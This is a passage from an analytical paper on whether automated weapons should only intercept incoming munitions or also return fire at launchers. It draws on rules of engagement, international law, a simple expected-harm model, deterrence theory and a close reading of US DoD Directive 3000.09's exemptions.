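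Mobile weapons leave much sooner. Taylor and Hojnicki list 1 to 2 minutes for a modern Russian self-propelled howitzer, 2 minutes for a truck-mounted BM-21 rocket launcher, and 3.5 minutes for the D-30, an older towed howitzer. A 155 mm shell fired in return takes another 75 seconds to fly 25 km, according to RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*.

If an army abolished every check and approval and its crews met the fastest standard, the first shells would land 185 seconds after detection. By then the BM-21 would have been gone for a minute, and of the three weapons above only the D-30 might still be there. Waiting for a human decision makes very little difference against a single launcher that fires once and drives off, because the counterstrike would miss it anyway.

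A slow decision does more harm when the shooter is a larger unit that keeps firing. Taylor and Hojnicki estimate that six guns need three minutes to fire 54 rounds and, on average, another six to get away, which gives the other side nine minutes to respond. Subtracting the 185 seconds, or 275 at the slower standard, leaves between about four and a half and six minutes for checking, clearing and approving. A well-drilled staff could manage that, but the average unit at Hohenfels, which took 12 minutes, would have hit an empty position. Guns that escape can fire again the same evening, so the harm from a slow decision includes the people they hit next time.

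Removing the human decision would not recover all the lost minutes, however. Taylor and Hojnicki attribute the delays to many causes, including too few people in the counterfire cell, soldiers who couldn't operate the fire-control computer, and staffs working from maps that didn't match. Units that rehearsed counterfire as a drill were faster. An army could probably save several minutes by fixing these problems and rehearsing, without changing the approval step.

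Times also vary widely in Ukraine. According to RUSI, Russian units take three minutes from finding a target to hitting it when everything works, and 30 minutes in other cases. Some Russian commanders formed improvised mortar teams that could fire without further clearance. Ukraine's towed guns were at a particular disadvantage when targeted because crews need several minutes to get them ready to move, according to RUSI's *The Role of Artillery in a War Between Russia and Ukraine*.

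Loitering munitions are drones that circle while they or their operators look for a target, then dive into it. Russia uses them against artillery, among other things, according to CEPA's *Adaptation Under Fire*. Unlike a shell, which can only hit the place where the launcher was, a drone can start there and follow the road. The launcher is therefore less likely to escape while people take a few minutes to decide, and the drone's camera may show them who is driving. But RUSI notes that crews often hear the Russian Lancet drone coming in time to scatter, and that its warhead is often too small to destroy the gun.

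### Who may approve returning fire

The basic document for US forces is the Standing Rules of Engagement, which the Secretary of Defense approves and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues. The full text is secret, according to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for military lawyers that reprints the unclassified parts. *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016), from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, cites the June 2005 version.

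US forces may act in self-defense against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that the rules protect. A rocket that lands in a US camp is plainly a hostile act. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent use of force, so the rules can also cover a launcher that is about to fire.

Under the text released by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, unit commanders "always retain the inherent right and obligation to exercise unit self-defense", which means protecting their own unit and other US forces nearby. A captain whose soldiers are being shelled by a mortar can fire back at it without asking Washington. The rules treat national self-defense separately, as the defense of the country, its forces and, in some circumstances, its citizens and their property. Corn examines how the rules fit these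 levels together with each soldier's individual right of self-defense in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*.

The captain may use only necessary force, and its nature, duration and scope must not go beyond what the threat requires. He may pursue attackers only while they continue to commit hostile acts or show hostile intent, which is hard to judge in rocket attacks. A crew that has fired its only rocket and is driving home may no longer threaten anyone. If the same crew has fired every night for a week, the captain could reasonably conclude that it still does. To decide, he needs information about the crew that the radar does not supply.

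Once the appropriate authority has declared an enemy force hostile, US troops may attack it without first seeing a hostile act, according to the Navy training text *Marine Corps Embassy Security Guards and other special security*. Counterfire against that enemy's guns is then ordinary combat. A battalion or battery can approve it because a senior official has already decided whom the United States is fighting.

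Armies have tended to confuse the two situations. Corn argues that years of counterinsurgency led US forces to confuse self-defense with the authority to attack enemy targets. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) likewise finds that many soldiers and military lawyers wrongly think of self-defense as the legal basis for using force in an armed conflict. This matters for counterstrikes because every unit commander has the authority to act in self-defense, so an army that classes more kinds of attack as self-defense lets more junior commanders approve them.

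### When the launch point is in another country

If the launch point lies in another country, international law adds conditions that a captain is poorly placed to judge. The UN Charter generally forbids states to use force against each other. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs" and requires states to report measures taken under this right to the Security Council immediately. Small incidents may not qualify as armed attacks. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice distinguished an armed attack from a "mere frontier incident", but the United States has long argued for a lower threshold.

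Customary law also requires force to be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary if nothing milder would deal with the attack, so shelling the launch point is hard to justify if the neighboring government has already arrested the rocket crew. Proportionality limits the response as a whole to what is needed to end or repel the attack. The damage need not be equal, so a victim hit by one rocket is neither entitled nor limited to firing one back. The law of armed conflict has a separate test for civilian harm, and a strike must pass both. A single shell fired at an isolated launcher might harm no civilians and still be unlawful because the country it landed in had done nothing to justify it.

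The victim also has to identify who was responsible for the attack. In October 1987, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the US flag. The United States concluded that Iranian forces had fired it from the Fao peninsula, Iraqi territory then occupied by Iran, and the US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms three days later. The launch point alone would have suggested that Iraq was responsible. In 2003, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States carried the burden of proof and had not shown that Iran was responsible for the missile.

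A state is generally responsible for an armed group's attack if it directed or controlled the operation, but giving the group weapons is not enough by itself. The United States and several other governments claim a right to strike an armed group inside a country that is unwilling or unable to stop it. Other states reject this claim. Relying on that claim is as much a political decision as a legal one, because the government has to defend the decision afterwards.

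The right person to approve a counterstrike can therefore change even when the radar data stay the same. A US battery in an allied country might come under mortar fire from 8 km away. If the launch point is on the ally's side of the border, in territory held by insurgents the two countries are already fighting, the battery's captain or the battalion above it can usually approve counterfire. If the launch point is across the border, in a state at peace with both countries, approval will probably have to come from a regional commander, the defense secretary or the president. The captain knows how urgently his soldiers need protection, but he doesn't know whether the neighboring government ordered the attack, what it will do if shells land on its soil, or whether his own government is prepared to fight it.

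Unit self-defense still applies at a border, so a captain whose soldiers are dying may be entitled to fire across it. Superiors who want to prevent this can write tighter rules of engagement for a particular mission, reserving that decision for themselves. They can also loosen control in advance, as South Korea has done for some attacks from North Korea.

Longer-range weapons also tend to fall under higher-ranking commanders. According to the Field Artillery Association's *Counterfire at the Corps and Division*, a US Army division mostly returns fire, while the corps above it uses long-range and air weapons to attack the enemy's artillery system as a whole.

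The split rule is therefore partly about the rank of the person who approves a counterstrike. A sergeant's approval would satisfy its wording, but a sergeant could not make most of the judgments that a strike on a neighboring state requires. A version that named the approving authority for each kind of counterstrike would be stricter, but slower for strikes that need the most senior approval. That delay matters less than it does for counterfire, because by the time a president has decided, the launcher has long since left, and the target is more likely to be a depot or a headquarters, which will still be there the next day.

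## Why a machine may stop the munition but not strike the shooter

Several arguments support treating interception and counterstrikes differently, but most draw the line in a slightly different place from the split rule. Calling interception "defensive" and counterstrikes "offensive" doesn't settle the matter, because *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* points out that weapons that automatically target the source of incoming fire blur that distinction.

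### Where each argument draws the line

Interception often has to happen within seconds, while a counterstrike can usually wait for minutes or days. This difference explains why armies automate interception, but it supports only the weaker rule that people should hand over decisions they are too slow to make. Under that rule, if a propeller drone gives a ship nine minutes' warning, a person should approve shooting it down. But if a camp's defenders have only a few minutes to hit six guns that are shelling it, a computer could return fire.

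Another argument, made by the US Navy engineer John Canning, is that militaries should let machines target machines and people target people. An interceptor destroys a rocket with nobody in it, whereas counterfire often kills a crew. Scharre adds that soldiers can climb out of a tank to avoid an attack on tanks, but can't stop being human. This argument supports a ban on automatic fire at people, which only partly overlaps with the split rule. That ban would still let a computer shell an unattended launcher that fires on a timer, even if a family lived next door.

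The place of impact matters because an interception normally happens over the defender's own territory or ships, while return fire may land in another country. Governments have often tolerated losing a drone that crossed a border, and Scharre suggests this may be because nobody disputed whose airspace it was in. But after Japan announced in 2013 that it would shoot down drones entering its territory, China, which claims some of the same islands, said it would treat a shootdown as an act of war. This argument supports a rule against automatic fire across borders or in disputed areas. It does not justify the split rule's requirement that a human also decide on counterfire at insurgents a few kilometers away in the same country.

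Interception leaves a government with a choice that a counterstrike removes. After intercepting a rocket, it can still strike the launcher an hour later, or decide not to. Once its guns have fired back, it can no longer choose restraint. This difference is more useful than reversibility, since nobody can undo either a counterstrike or the mistaken interception of an airliner. Every counterstrike removes this choice, so the argument supports the split rule itself. The argument is weaker if leaders would nearly always strike back anyway, which is a question for the historical record and wargames.

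Only the counterstrike also depends on knowing who attacked. A rocket heading for a barracks is worth stopping whether it came from an army, a militia or a soldier who misheard an order, but a counterstrike goes wrong if it hits somebody who had nothing to do with the attack. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI could make attackers harder to identify, through weapons that are difficult to trace and disinformation that hides the perpetrator. This is an argument for good evidence more than for human control, and software might one day weigh evidence better than a tired officer. For now, the officer can look for evidence that the radar doesn't collect, such as by phoning the neighboring army.

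### Who answers for starting a war

A counterstrike can start a war, and most countries restrict who may decide to start one. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *Delegating war initiation to machines* (2024) that letting a system use force by itself may in effect delegate this decision to a machine. States might come to see such systems as necessary against hypersonic missiles. Deeks wants them to check first whether their law lets a leader delegate the decision, and to ask whether the leader should.

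In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) describe how this could happen unintentionally, for example when two countries' underwater drones react to each other. They think researchers have focused on AI in battle and neglected its role in decisions to go to war. They also worry that systems that seem to reason like people will tempt leaders to give up responsibility for those decisions.

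A president who orders the system switched on is deciding about a crisis she hasn't yet seen, even if she takes responsibility for its strikes. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers agreed that if the Soviets shot down a U-2 spy plane over Cuba, the United States would attack. Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, later recalled that when a U-2 was shot down, they thought it might have been an accident and changed their minds. An automatic system programmed with the original plan would have attacked.

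The responsibility argument is strong for strikes that could start or widen a war, but weaker for counterfire in a war that a government's senior leaders have already chosen to fight. It therefore supports control by high-ranking people over some counterstrikes, but does little to settle whether a sergeant should approve the rest.

*Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018) describes what an automatic system would have to do to act lawfully: recognize an armed attack, choose a response, and keep that response necessary and proportionate. Machine learning needs many past examples, but there have been relatively few internationally recognized armed attacks since 1945. Proportionality is also harder to calculate than the likely civilian deaths from one strike, because it involves weighing the overall harm to the other state against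 the aims of the defense. Still, Deeks, Lubell and Murray think solving that problem may only be a matter of time.

Deeks and colleagues make roughly the same distinction as the split rule. They contrast existing automatic defenses, which react to incoming threats, with future systems that could launch counterattacks and draw on a country's entire armed forces. If two states had such systems, they might be in an armed conflict before either knew it. But the safeguards they suggest are looser than the split rule. These include limits on what the algorithm may do and an alarm under certain conditions, neither of which requires a person to approve the strike.

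Mistakes may also have worse consequences when a machine makes them. In a policy brief in Erskine (2025), *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Deeks suggests that adversaries may forgive human error more readily than machine error. She concludes that states should hesitate to deploy systems that are no more accurate than people. Her claim about forgiveness is a conjecture, and even if it is right, her argument would still allow automatic counterstrikes once machines made clearly fewer mistakes than people.

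### A simple test for delegating a shot

A small model puts most of these considerations together. Let p be the chance that an alarm is genuine, S the harm that firing at once prevents compared with waiting for a person, and F the harm of a mistaken shot. Automatic fire prevents S with probability p and causes F with probability 1 − p. If a person with more time would avoid the mistake, delegating the shot to the machine makes sense when

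pS > (1 − p)F

This is the same as requiring p > F/(S + F). All the numbers in the table are illustrative and use an arbitrary scale of harm.

| Shot | p | S | F | pS | (1 − p)F | Delegate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interception of a rocket | 0.9 | 100 | 1 | 90 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Counterstrike into a country at peace | 0.9 | 20 | 1,000 | 18 | 100 | No |
| Counterfire between armies at war | 0.9 | 20 | 50 | 18 | 5 | Yes |
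| Interception of what may be an airliner | 0.9 | 100 | 1,000 | 90 | 100 | No |

The first two rows give the split rule. Interception would pass even if 98 alarms in 100 were false, because a mistaken interception usually wastes only some ammunition. The counterstrike would pass only if p were above about 98%.

The other two rows don't fit the rule. Between armies already at war, a misdirected shell does less political damage, and with these numbers a computer could fire back. If the target might be an airliner, even the interception should wait. The model supports a rule based on how much harm a mistake would do. The split rule is a rough version of that, but soldiers can follow it without estimating S and F under fire. It is too strict in some wars, and too lax near an airport if the engagement zones are badly set.

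Using 0.9 for both kinds of shot also makes the counterstrike look better than it is. An interception is "genuine" as long as a munition is heading for something worth protecting. A counterstrike also needs an accurate launch point and the right culprit. If these three conditions have independent probabilities of 99%, 90% and 90%, p falls to about 80% for the counterstrike. The expected harm from mistakes then rises to 200, against a benefit of 16.

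It is optimistic to assume that a person would avoid every mistake. If the person catches only a fraction c of the false alarms and approves the rest, the right-hand side becomes (1 − p)cF. In the table's second row, waiting for the human decision is then worthwhile only if c is above 18%, which an officer who approves nearly everything the screen shows wouldn't reach.

### When someone else chooses the false alarms

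So far p has been a rate an engineer could measure, like the failure rate of a pump. Suppose a radar raises 100 alarms in a year about attacks from South, and 90 of them are genuine, so p is 0.9. Now add the armed group from the earlier example, which fires one rocket from South just after a ceasefire to restart the war. The yearly rate only drops from 90 in 100 to 90 in 101. But if South's army is keeping the ceasefire, the chance that this particular alarm shows an attack by South is zero. The group has also chosen a moment when F is highest.

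The rate also depends on the defender's policy. Suppose the group values a North–South war at 20 and puts the harm to itself from a launch, including the risk of capture, at 10. If automatic guns return fire after 95% of launches, the group's expected gain is 19, which is more than 10, so it will fire. If a human officer would order a counterstrike only 30% of the time, the expected gain falls to 6 and firing isn't worth it. These numbers are also invented, but they show why the army can't measure p first and then automate. Automating the counterstrike gives other people a reason to create false alarms, which lowers p.

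The group gains much less from automatic interception. The rocket is real, so shooting it down is right whoever fired it. The group could send decoys to waste interceptors, or watch where the defenses fire from. If half of all alarms were decoys, interception would still pass the test, by 50 to 0.5. A wasted shot does more harm as the magazine empties, because the next missile may be real and meet no defense. If F rose to 100, the two sides of the test would be equal, so a defender running low on interceptors should make its automatic mode more selective or ask a person.

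With an automatic counterstrike, the group decides when North's guns fire and, by choosing where to launch, what they hit. It could launch from beside a school. Deeks and colleagues describe a cyber version, in which an attacker uses hijacked computers in a third country to attack a victim that has automated its self-defense. If the attacker works through the third country's critical infrastructure, the automatic response damages it and gives that country a reason to fight the victim. Fake messages and forged videos could make the third country look guiltier. A human officer can be fooled in the same ways, but the attacker can't predict a person's reaction as reliably as a machine's.

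*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses a similar problem with automatic penalties, such as a mechanism that degrades a state's weapons or AI systems when a trigger signal arrives. The greater the penalty, the more certain a state subject to it will want to be that an adversary can't manipulate the signal. A single radar track is a poor trigger by that standard, because anyone with a truck and a rocket can produce one.

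### Flash war and limited return fire

A provocateur relies on two sides reacting to each other, and Scharre's flash-war argument is that automated forces could start such a cycle without one. In the US stock market crash of May 6, 2010, a program was selling 75,000 futures contracts at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. An automatic five-second halt in trading allowed prices to recover. Two armies whose radars automatically triggered their guns would have the same feedback, with no automatic halt to interrupt it.

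Scharre doesn't expect a physical war to get out of control in seconds, because missiles and ships take time to move. Bradford Tousley, then an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told him that even a hypersonic weapon might need 20 minutes to travel 700 miles. Scharre thinks accidents with autonomous weapons would more likely unfold over minutes or hours, which would give people some chance to step in. But he considers a flash war in cyberspace a real possibility, although he knew of no public case of a system that hacks back automatically.

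Guns at short range are a harder case than missiles. If each army's computer took 30 seconds to track a shell, aim and fire, it could fire back while the first shell was still in the air. In 12 minutes, the average time US and allied units at Hohenfels took to return fire once, the two armies could exchange 24 volleys. Most headquarters could not find out what was happening that quickly.

Larger systems would make the feedback more dangerous. Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of military technology, told Scharre that she worried less about a single robot than about networks in which one machine's permission to defend itself is linked to other systems. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a much worse scenario, in which automatic defense policies start out narrow but lead to excessive counterattacks, and each boundary violation triggers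 a deeper one.

Requiring a human decision for counterstrikes would interrupt this feedback even if only one side required it. The other side's guns might still return fire after the first shell, but the exchange would then stop until a person decided to continue it. Automatic interception doesn't sustain this feedback in the same way, unless the other side's radar misidentifies an interceptor as an attack.

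Yet Scharre would allow some automatic return fire. He finds it hard to imagine that armies would send expensive uncrewed vehicles into danger with no way to defend themselves if they lost contact with their operators, for example because of jamming. If the defensive action is "limited and proportionate", he thinks the risks might be manageable. He also proposes informal "rules of the road" for armed robots in tense areas. A robot would fire only after someone shot at it, and its response would have to be small, proportionate to the attack and aimed only at the attacker. He thinks states would have an interest in following such rules without a treaty, because everyone would know that robots return fire when shot at.

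This is looser than the split rule, which has no exception for a robot under fire. Scharre grants that a clever adversary could exploit the rules by shooting at a robot and then hiding behind civilians so that the robot kills the civilians. He also expects the rules to collapse in a full-scale war, but doesn't count this against them, because their purpose is to prevent such a war.

The model supports a stricter position than Scharre's. A robot's return fire may do less damage than an artillery strike, which would make F smaller, but S is also smaller because nobody is inside the vehicle. If S is 5, F is 50 and p is still 0.9, automatic return fire narrowly fails the test, because pS is 4.5 and (1 − p)F is 5. The result would change if the robot were guarding people. But the robot could often drive away or shoot down the incoming grenade, and the split rule allows both.

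### Does automatic retaliation deter better?

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a country can sometimes gain by giving up its freedom to back down. Herman Kahn, another Cold War strategist, illustrated the idea with two drivers speeding towards each other. If one visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve. Guns that always fire back would be a similar commitment, because the enemy couldn't hope for a president who hesitates. An army that follows the split rule gives up this commitment, and might suffer attacks that a more certain response would have prevented.

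The commitment works only if the enemy believes in it. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, imagined the 1962 blockade of Cuba with uncrewed American ships programmed to fire on any Soviet ship that crossed the line. The Soviets would then have had to turn back to avoid a fight. But the United States would never have let them inspect the code, and it would have claimed the ships were programmed this way even if it had been bluffing. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) found, in a model of cyberattacks, that signals of a defender's ability to retaliate can sometimes deter an attacker who can't verify them.

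Deterrence also doesn't require certainty. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models an alliance whose members vote on whether to retaliate. An attacker gains B if nobody retaliates and loses C if the alliance does, so it attacks only when the chance of retaliation is below B/(B + C). If B is 10 and C is 40, a 20% chance is enough to deter it. If C is only 5, the chance has to be about 67%. The objection is therefore stronger for a few shells fired at a launch point than for a heavy strike the next day, which a government has time to consider.

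Using the extra time to consult more people can make retaliation more reliable. If each of four members votes to retaliate in 90% of genuine attacks and 10% of false alarms, and three must agree, the alliance retaliates in about 95% of genuine attacks and 0.4% of false alarms. In Aambø's simulations, letting one country decide performed worst, and a majority was usually the best threshold. The calculation assumes that the members judge independently, which Aambø admits is unlikely. Voting would help much less if all four relied on the same radar screen.

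More retaliation can weaken deterrence when the victim may blame the wrong party. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies a defender who sees only an unreliable signal of who attacked. A state is deterred by how much attacking would increase the punishment it can expect. Suppose North's automatic guns would hit South 95% of the time if South attacked, but 50% of the time even if it didn't, because armed groups keep firing from its territory. Attacking then adds 45 percentage points to South's risk. With human approval, the figures might be 70% and 5%, so attacking would add 65 points, and North would deter South more while retaliating less often.

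Baliga and colleagues find that a defender deters better if it can commit itself in advance, which supports Schelling, but that it should not always commit to retaliating more after every signal. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, published in The National Interest, they accept the general theory that more aggressive retaliation deters more attacks, but argue that this is less clear for cyberattacks. A launch point is usually better evidence of who attacked than the trace of a hack, so their result applies only partly to rockets. It applies best where several armed groups share the same hills.

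In Schelling's theory, as *Demonstrating Restraint* summarizes it, deterrence needs a credible threat if the adversary attacks and credible restraint if it doesn't. A gun that a third party can set off makes that restraint less credible. Schelling also thought one of the greatest dangers to peace was the advantage of acting quickly in a crisis.

Assured retaliation can reduce that pressure to hurry. The Soviet Union reportedly built a system called Perimeter to ensure nuclear retaliation even if a first strike killed its leaders. In theory, those leaders then had no need to launch on an ambiguous warning. Accounts differ, but according to one, even this system would have passed the final decision to a human, a duty officer in a bunker.

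### Launchers that escape and magazines that run dry

A more practical objection is that a launcher that gets away while people deliberate can fire again. The harm from those later attacks belongs in S. If they would do 100 units of harm, and automatic fire raises the chance of destroying the launcher from 20% to 40%, S is 20, the figure in the table. S is close to zero for a single launcher that drives off straight after firing, but it could be much larger for a battery that keeps firing. With p at 0.9 and F at 1,000, S would have to exceed about 111 before an automatic counterstrike passed. Against an enemy army in open war, with F at 50, S would have to exceed only about 6.

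Competition could push S upwards. Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary whom Scharre quoted on the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked how the United States would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that make bad decisions but make them faster. Scharre likes the idea of a speed limit on warfare but doesn't know how anyone could impose one. An army whose guns come under fire within 30 seconds of every shot will find it harder to wait for approval of its own counterfire. This is probably the most serious problem for the split rule in a large war, but it matters much less in a border incident, where a mistake could start the war.

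An enemy can also wear down a defender who only intercepts. If a base has 300 interceptors and fires two at each rocket, an attacker who launches ten rockets a night will empty its magazines in 15 nights and can then hit the base freely. But the split rule allows a commander to use those 15 nights to approve a strike on the launchers or the depot that supplies them. Israel's strikes inside Iran in 2026 may have cut the number of missiles its defenses had to face. If the attacker instead fires 150 rockets at once, the magazines empty within minutes, but an automatic counterstrike couldn't stop rockets already in the air.

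The defender runs out of interceptors if its government refuses every request to strike back, for instance because the launchers are in a country it doesn't want to fight. The government may be wrong to refuse, but automating the counterstrike would overrule it.

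## How US policy exempts supervised defensive weapons

Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised defensive weapons from its senior review. For bases and crewed ships, the exemption probably covers only weapons that shoot at incoming munitions, which would make it nearly the same as the split rule. The wording is looser for uncrewed vehicles, and a weapon that fires at the launcher might qualify.

### The senior review

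The Department of Defense's 2023 policy requires three officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

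Before development, the officials check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment" and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check that the weapon will finish each engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intend, or else stop or request more input. Before fielding, they look for evidence that the weapon was tested realistically, its operators are trained, the legal review is complete, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

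Both approvals come fairly late. Formal development starts only after engineers complete a preliminary design, and "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments. So an artillery unit could probably connect a radar to a howitzer on a training range and let it return fire at dummy launchers before it needed senior approval.

Approval also covers only what the officials reviewed. If they approved an unsupervised gun for shooting down drones, and the Army then added launch points to its targets, the new version would need two new approvals. Substantial changes to the algorithms, the mission, the environment or the enemy's expected countermeasures would also require both approvals again.

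The 2023 text also created a working group to support the reviewers. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist quoted earlier on the Cuban blockade, was the Pentagon official in charge of the update. He told reporters that the group gathers information and that senior officials still make the decision (Breaking Defense, 2023).

It is unclear how often the review has been used. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the directive had not yet required any weapon to undergo it. According to the article, this could mean either that no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review or that any that did had received a waiver. The exemptions make the first explanation more plausible, since the best-known automatic weapons, such as Phalanx, are supervised defenses.

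### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense issued the original directive in November 2012. A 2017 revision only updated titles and references, so the exemptions stayed the same until January 2023. The table compares the two versions.

| Provision | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets of supervised defenses | Anything except humans | Materiel |
| Purpose | Local defense, to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks | The same |
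| Bases with people | Static defense | Static defense, including by a networked weapon located elsewhere |
| Crewed vehicles and ships | Onboard defense | Onboard or networked defense |
| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption for supervised defense | Exempt, with no condition about the type of attack |
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt, but on an uncrewed vehicle they must not pick new targets after losing contact | Exempt if they have no autonomous mode |
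| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons against materiel | Exempt | Exempt |
| Record of the exemption | No specific duty | Program should document it twice |
| Waiver for urgent need | Could not cover the legal review | No such exception |

The 2023 revision widened the exemptions in at least two ways, although the Pentagon presented it as modest. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the core of the directive remained unchanged, and that the department was responding to advances in technology and changes in its structure and the security environment. That is a fair description of the review itself.

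In 2012 the exemption for ships covered only onboard defense, such as a gun protecting the ship it sits on. The 2023 text added networked defense, such as a launcher on one ship that protects another, or a launcher on a hill that protects a base some distance away. A launcher 15 km in front of a base can engage a propeller drone about five minutes before the drone arrives, leaving time for a second attempt. But the launcher may also be 15 km closer to a border. The exemption doesn't limit where the interception takes place, so it could cover a weapon that shoots down drones over a neighboring country, as long as the purpose is "local defense".

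The 2023 text also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels from senior review. Under the 2012 text, a supervised gun that protected a crewed patrol boat from missiles needed no such review, but the same gun on an uncrewed boat did. By 2023, navies and armies were buying more uncrewed craft.

The 2023 text drops a 2012 rule that barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from starting to choose its own targets when its radio link failed. This may matter less than it appears to, because a weapon intended to choose its own targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode and so no longer counts as purely semi-autonomous. It might still qualify as a supervised defense, but its operator must be able to stop an engagement even when something fails, and the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. A weapon that keeps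 choosing targets while its operator can't reach it would therefore seem to need the senior review.

### Does the exemption cover fire at the launcher?

Paragraph 1.2.d(2) exempts supervised weapons that engage "materiel targets for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", if they protect staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships. The wording most naturally refers to incoming weapons rather than the launchers that fire them. Soldiers normally speak of intercepting a missile in flight, but of attacking or destroying a launcher. The word "local" also supports this reading, because launchers are often tens of kilometers away.

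A program manager could still argue that automatic counterfire is exempt, because the object of "intercept" is the attack, not the munition, and an attack can consist of many rounds. In the earlier example, six guns need three minutes to fire 54 rounds. If a computer took 30 seconds to locate them and fire back, and its shells flew for 75 seconds, the guns would still have 75 seconds of firing left. Hitting all six then would prevent about 22 rounds, and in that sense the counterfire would have cut off an attack in progress.

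This reading is possible but strained. If destroying the source of an attack counted as intercepting it, bombing the depot that supplied the shells might count too, and "intercept" would hardly limit anything. The reading also fits poorly with the rest of the paragraph, which describes what systems like Phalanx and Patriot do.

The directive's flow chart is less helpful. It has four questions, and a "yes" to any of them means the weapon goes through the ordinary purchasing process without senior review. The question about bases and crewed vehicles is whether the weapon is a supervised "anti-materiel system" that defends them "against time-critical or saturation attacks". It omits the words "local" and "intercept", so someone who used only the chart could answer "yes" for a howitzer that shells launchers during a saturation attack. But the chart is only an aid for deciding whether a weapon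 needs review, so the fuller wording in the policy paragraph should prevail.

Paragraph 1.2.d(3), on uncrewed vehicles, is harder to read narrowly. It exempts supervised weapons that attack "materiel targets for defending" uncrewed craft, on land or at sea, that are deployed on operations. It does not mention interception, local defense, or time-critical or saturation attacks. A truck that has just fired a missile at a drone boat is materiel, and destroying it might well defend the boat from another missile. Read literally, the exemption could cover a weapon on the boat that automatically fires at the truck.

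When drafters include a condition in one clause and omit it from the next, readers normally assume the omission is deliberate, which supports this interpretation. The flow chart omits the same condition, so a drafting error is less likely.

But under the literal reading, a destroyer with 300 people on board could use the exemption only for a weapon that intercepts attacks, while an empty boat beside it could use the exemption for one that destroys launchers. It is hard to see why the Pentagon would want looser rules for protecting a machine than for protecting a crew. The drafters may have assumed that "defending" a vehicle means stopping what is flying at it. Garamone's account, in which the core of the policy did not change, also fits this narrower reading better, since an exemption for automatic counterstrikes would have been a large change. Still, neither the text nor the public explanations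 of the 2023 revision rule out the literal reading. The difference would matter most for armed uncrewed vessels that return fire.

The table applies the 2023 text to some examples.

| Weapon | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|
| Supervised gun that shoots down rockets aimed at a base | No |
| The same gun with nobody able to stop it | Yes |
| Howitzer that fires after an officer has selected the launch point | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
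| Supervised howitzer that automatically shells launch points to protect a base | Probably yes |
| Supervised gun on an uncrewed boat that shoots down missiles | No |
| Supervised gun on an uncrewed boat that fires at launchers | Unclear |
| Automatic jammer that cuts a drone's radio link | No |

The exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons leaves another gap, because it requires neither supervision nor an incoming attack. A jammer that automatically disrupted the radar of an enemy missile battery would therefore be exempt, even if the battery were across a border. The 2012 glossary classed electronic attack as "a form of fires". On that definition, US policy already exempts one kind of automatic counterstrike from senior review, although it is the kind least likely to kill anyone.

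The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, so an automatic system that hacks back at an attacker wouldn't need this review. It also does not apply to systems that are not weapons, which matters for the argument over whether targeting software should count as one. Another exclusion covers "unguided munitions", which include most artillery shells. This exclusion must concern only the shell and not the system that selects a target for it, so it doesn't exempt a radar-controlled howitzer from the whole policy. Phalanx also fires unguided rounds, and if that were enough to exempt a gun, Phalanx would not need the separate exemption for defending ships, which seems to describe just this sort of weapon.

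### Whether a crewed aircraft is materiel

The 2012 text barred exempt weapons from "selecting humans as targets". The 2023 text limits them to "materiel" targets, as defined in the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. That definition roughly covers the items that armed forces need to equip and support their activities, and older editions listed ships, tanks and aircraft as examples. A fighter jet fits this definition even with a pilot inside.

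On that reading, a weapon that automatically shoots down a crewed bomber can still be exempt. The 2012 wording probably allowed this too, because the weapon's selected target would be the aircraft, not the pilot. The reading also fits existing practice, since the Aegis system's automatic mode could shoot down crewed aircraft.

If the drafters had wanted "materiel" to exclude occupied equipment, they could have written "uncrewed", since they distinguished crewed from uncrewed platforms elsewhere in the same paragraph. Someone could object that the change from "not humans" to "materiel" was meant to protect people more fully, and that a weapon aimed at an occupied cockpit is effectively aimed at a person. This is a reasonable view of what the policy ought to be, but the wording suggests the drafters did not adopt it.

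The same logic applies on the ground. A weapon that selected a mortar as its target would meet the materiel condition, even though its fire would very likely kill the three soldiers loading the mortar. The materiel condition therefore does little to keep automatic fire away from launch sites, and that restriction depends mostly on the word "intercept".

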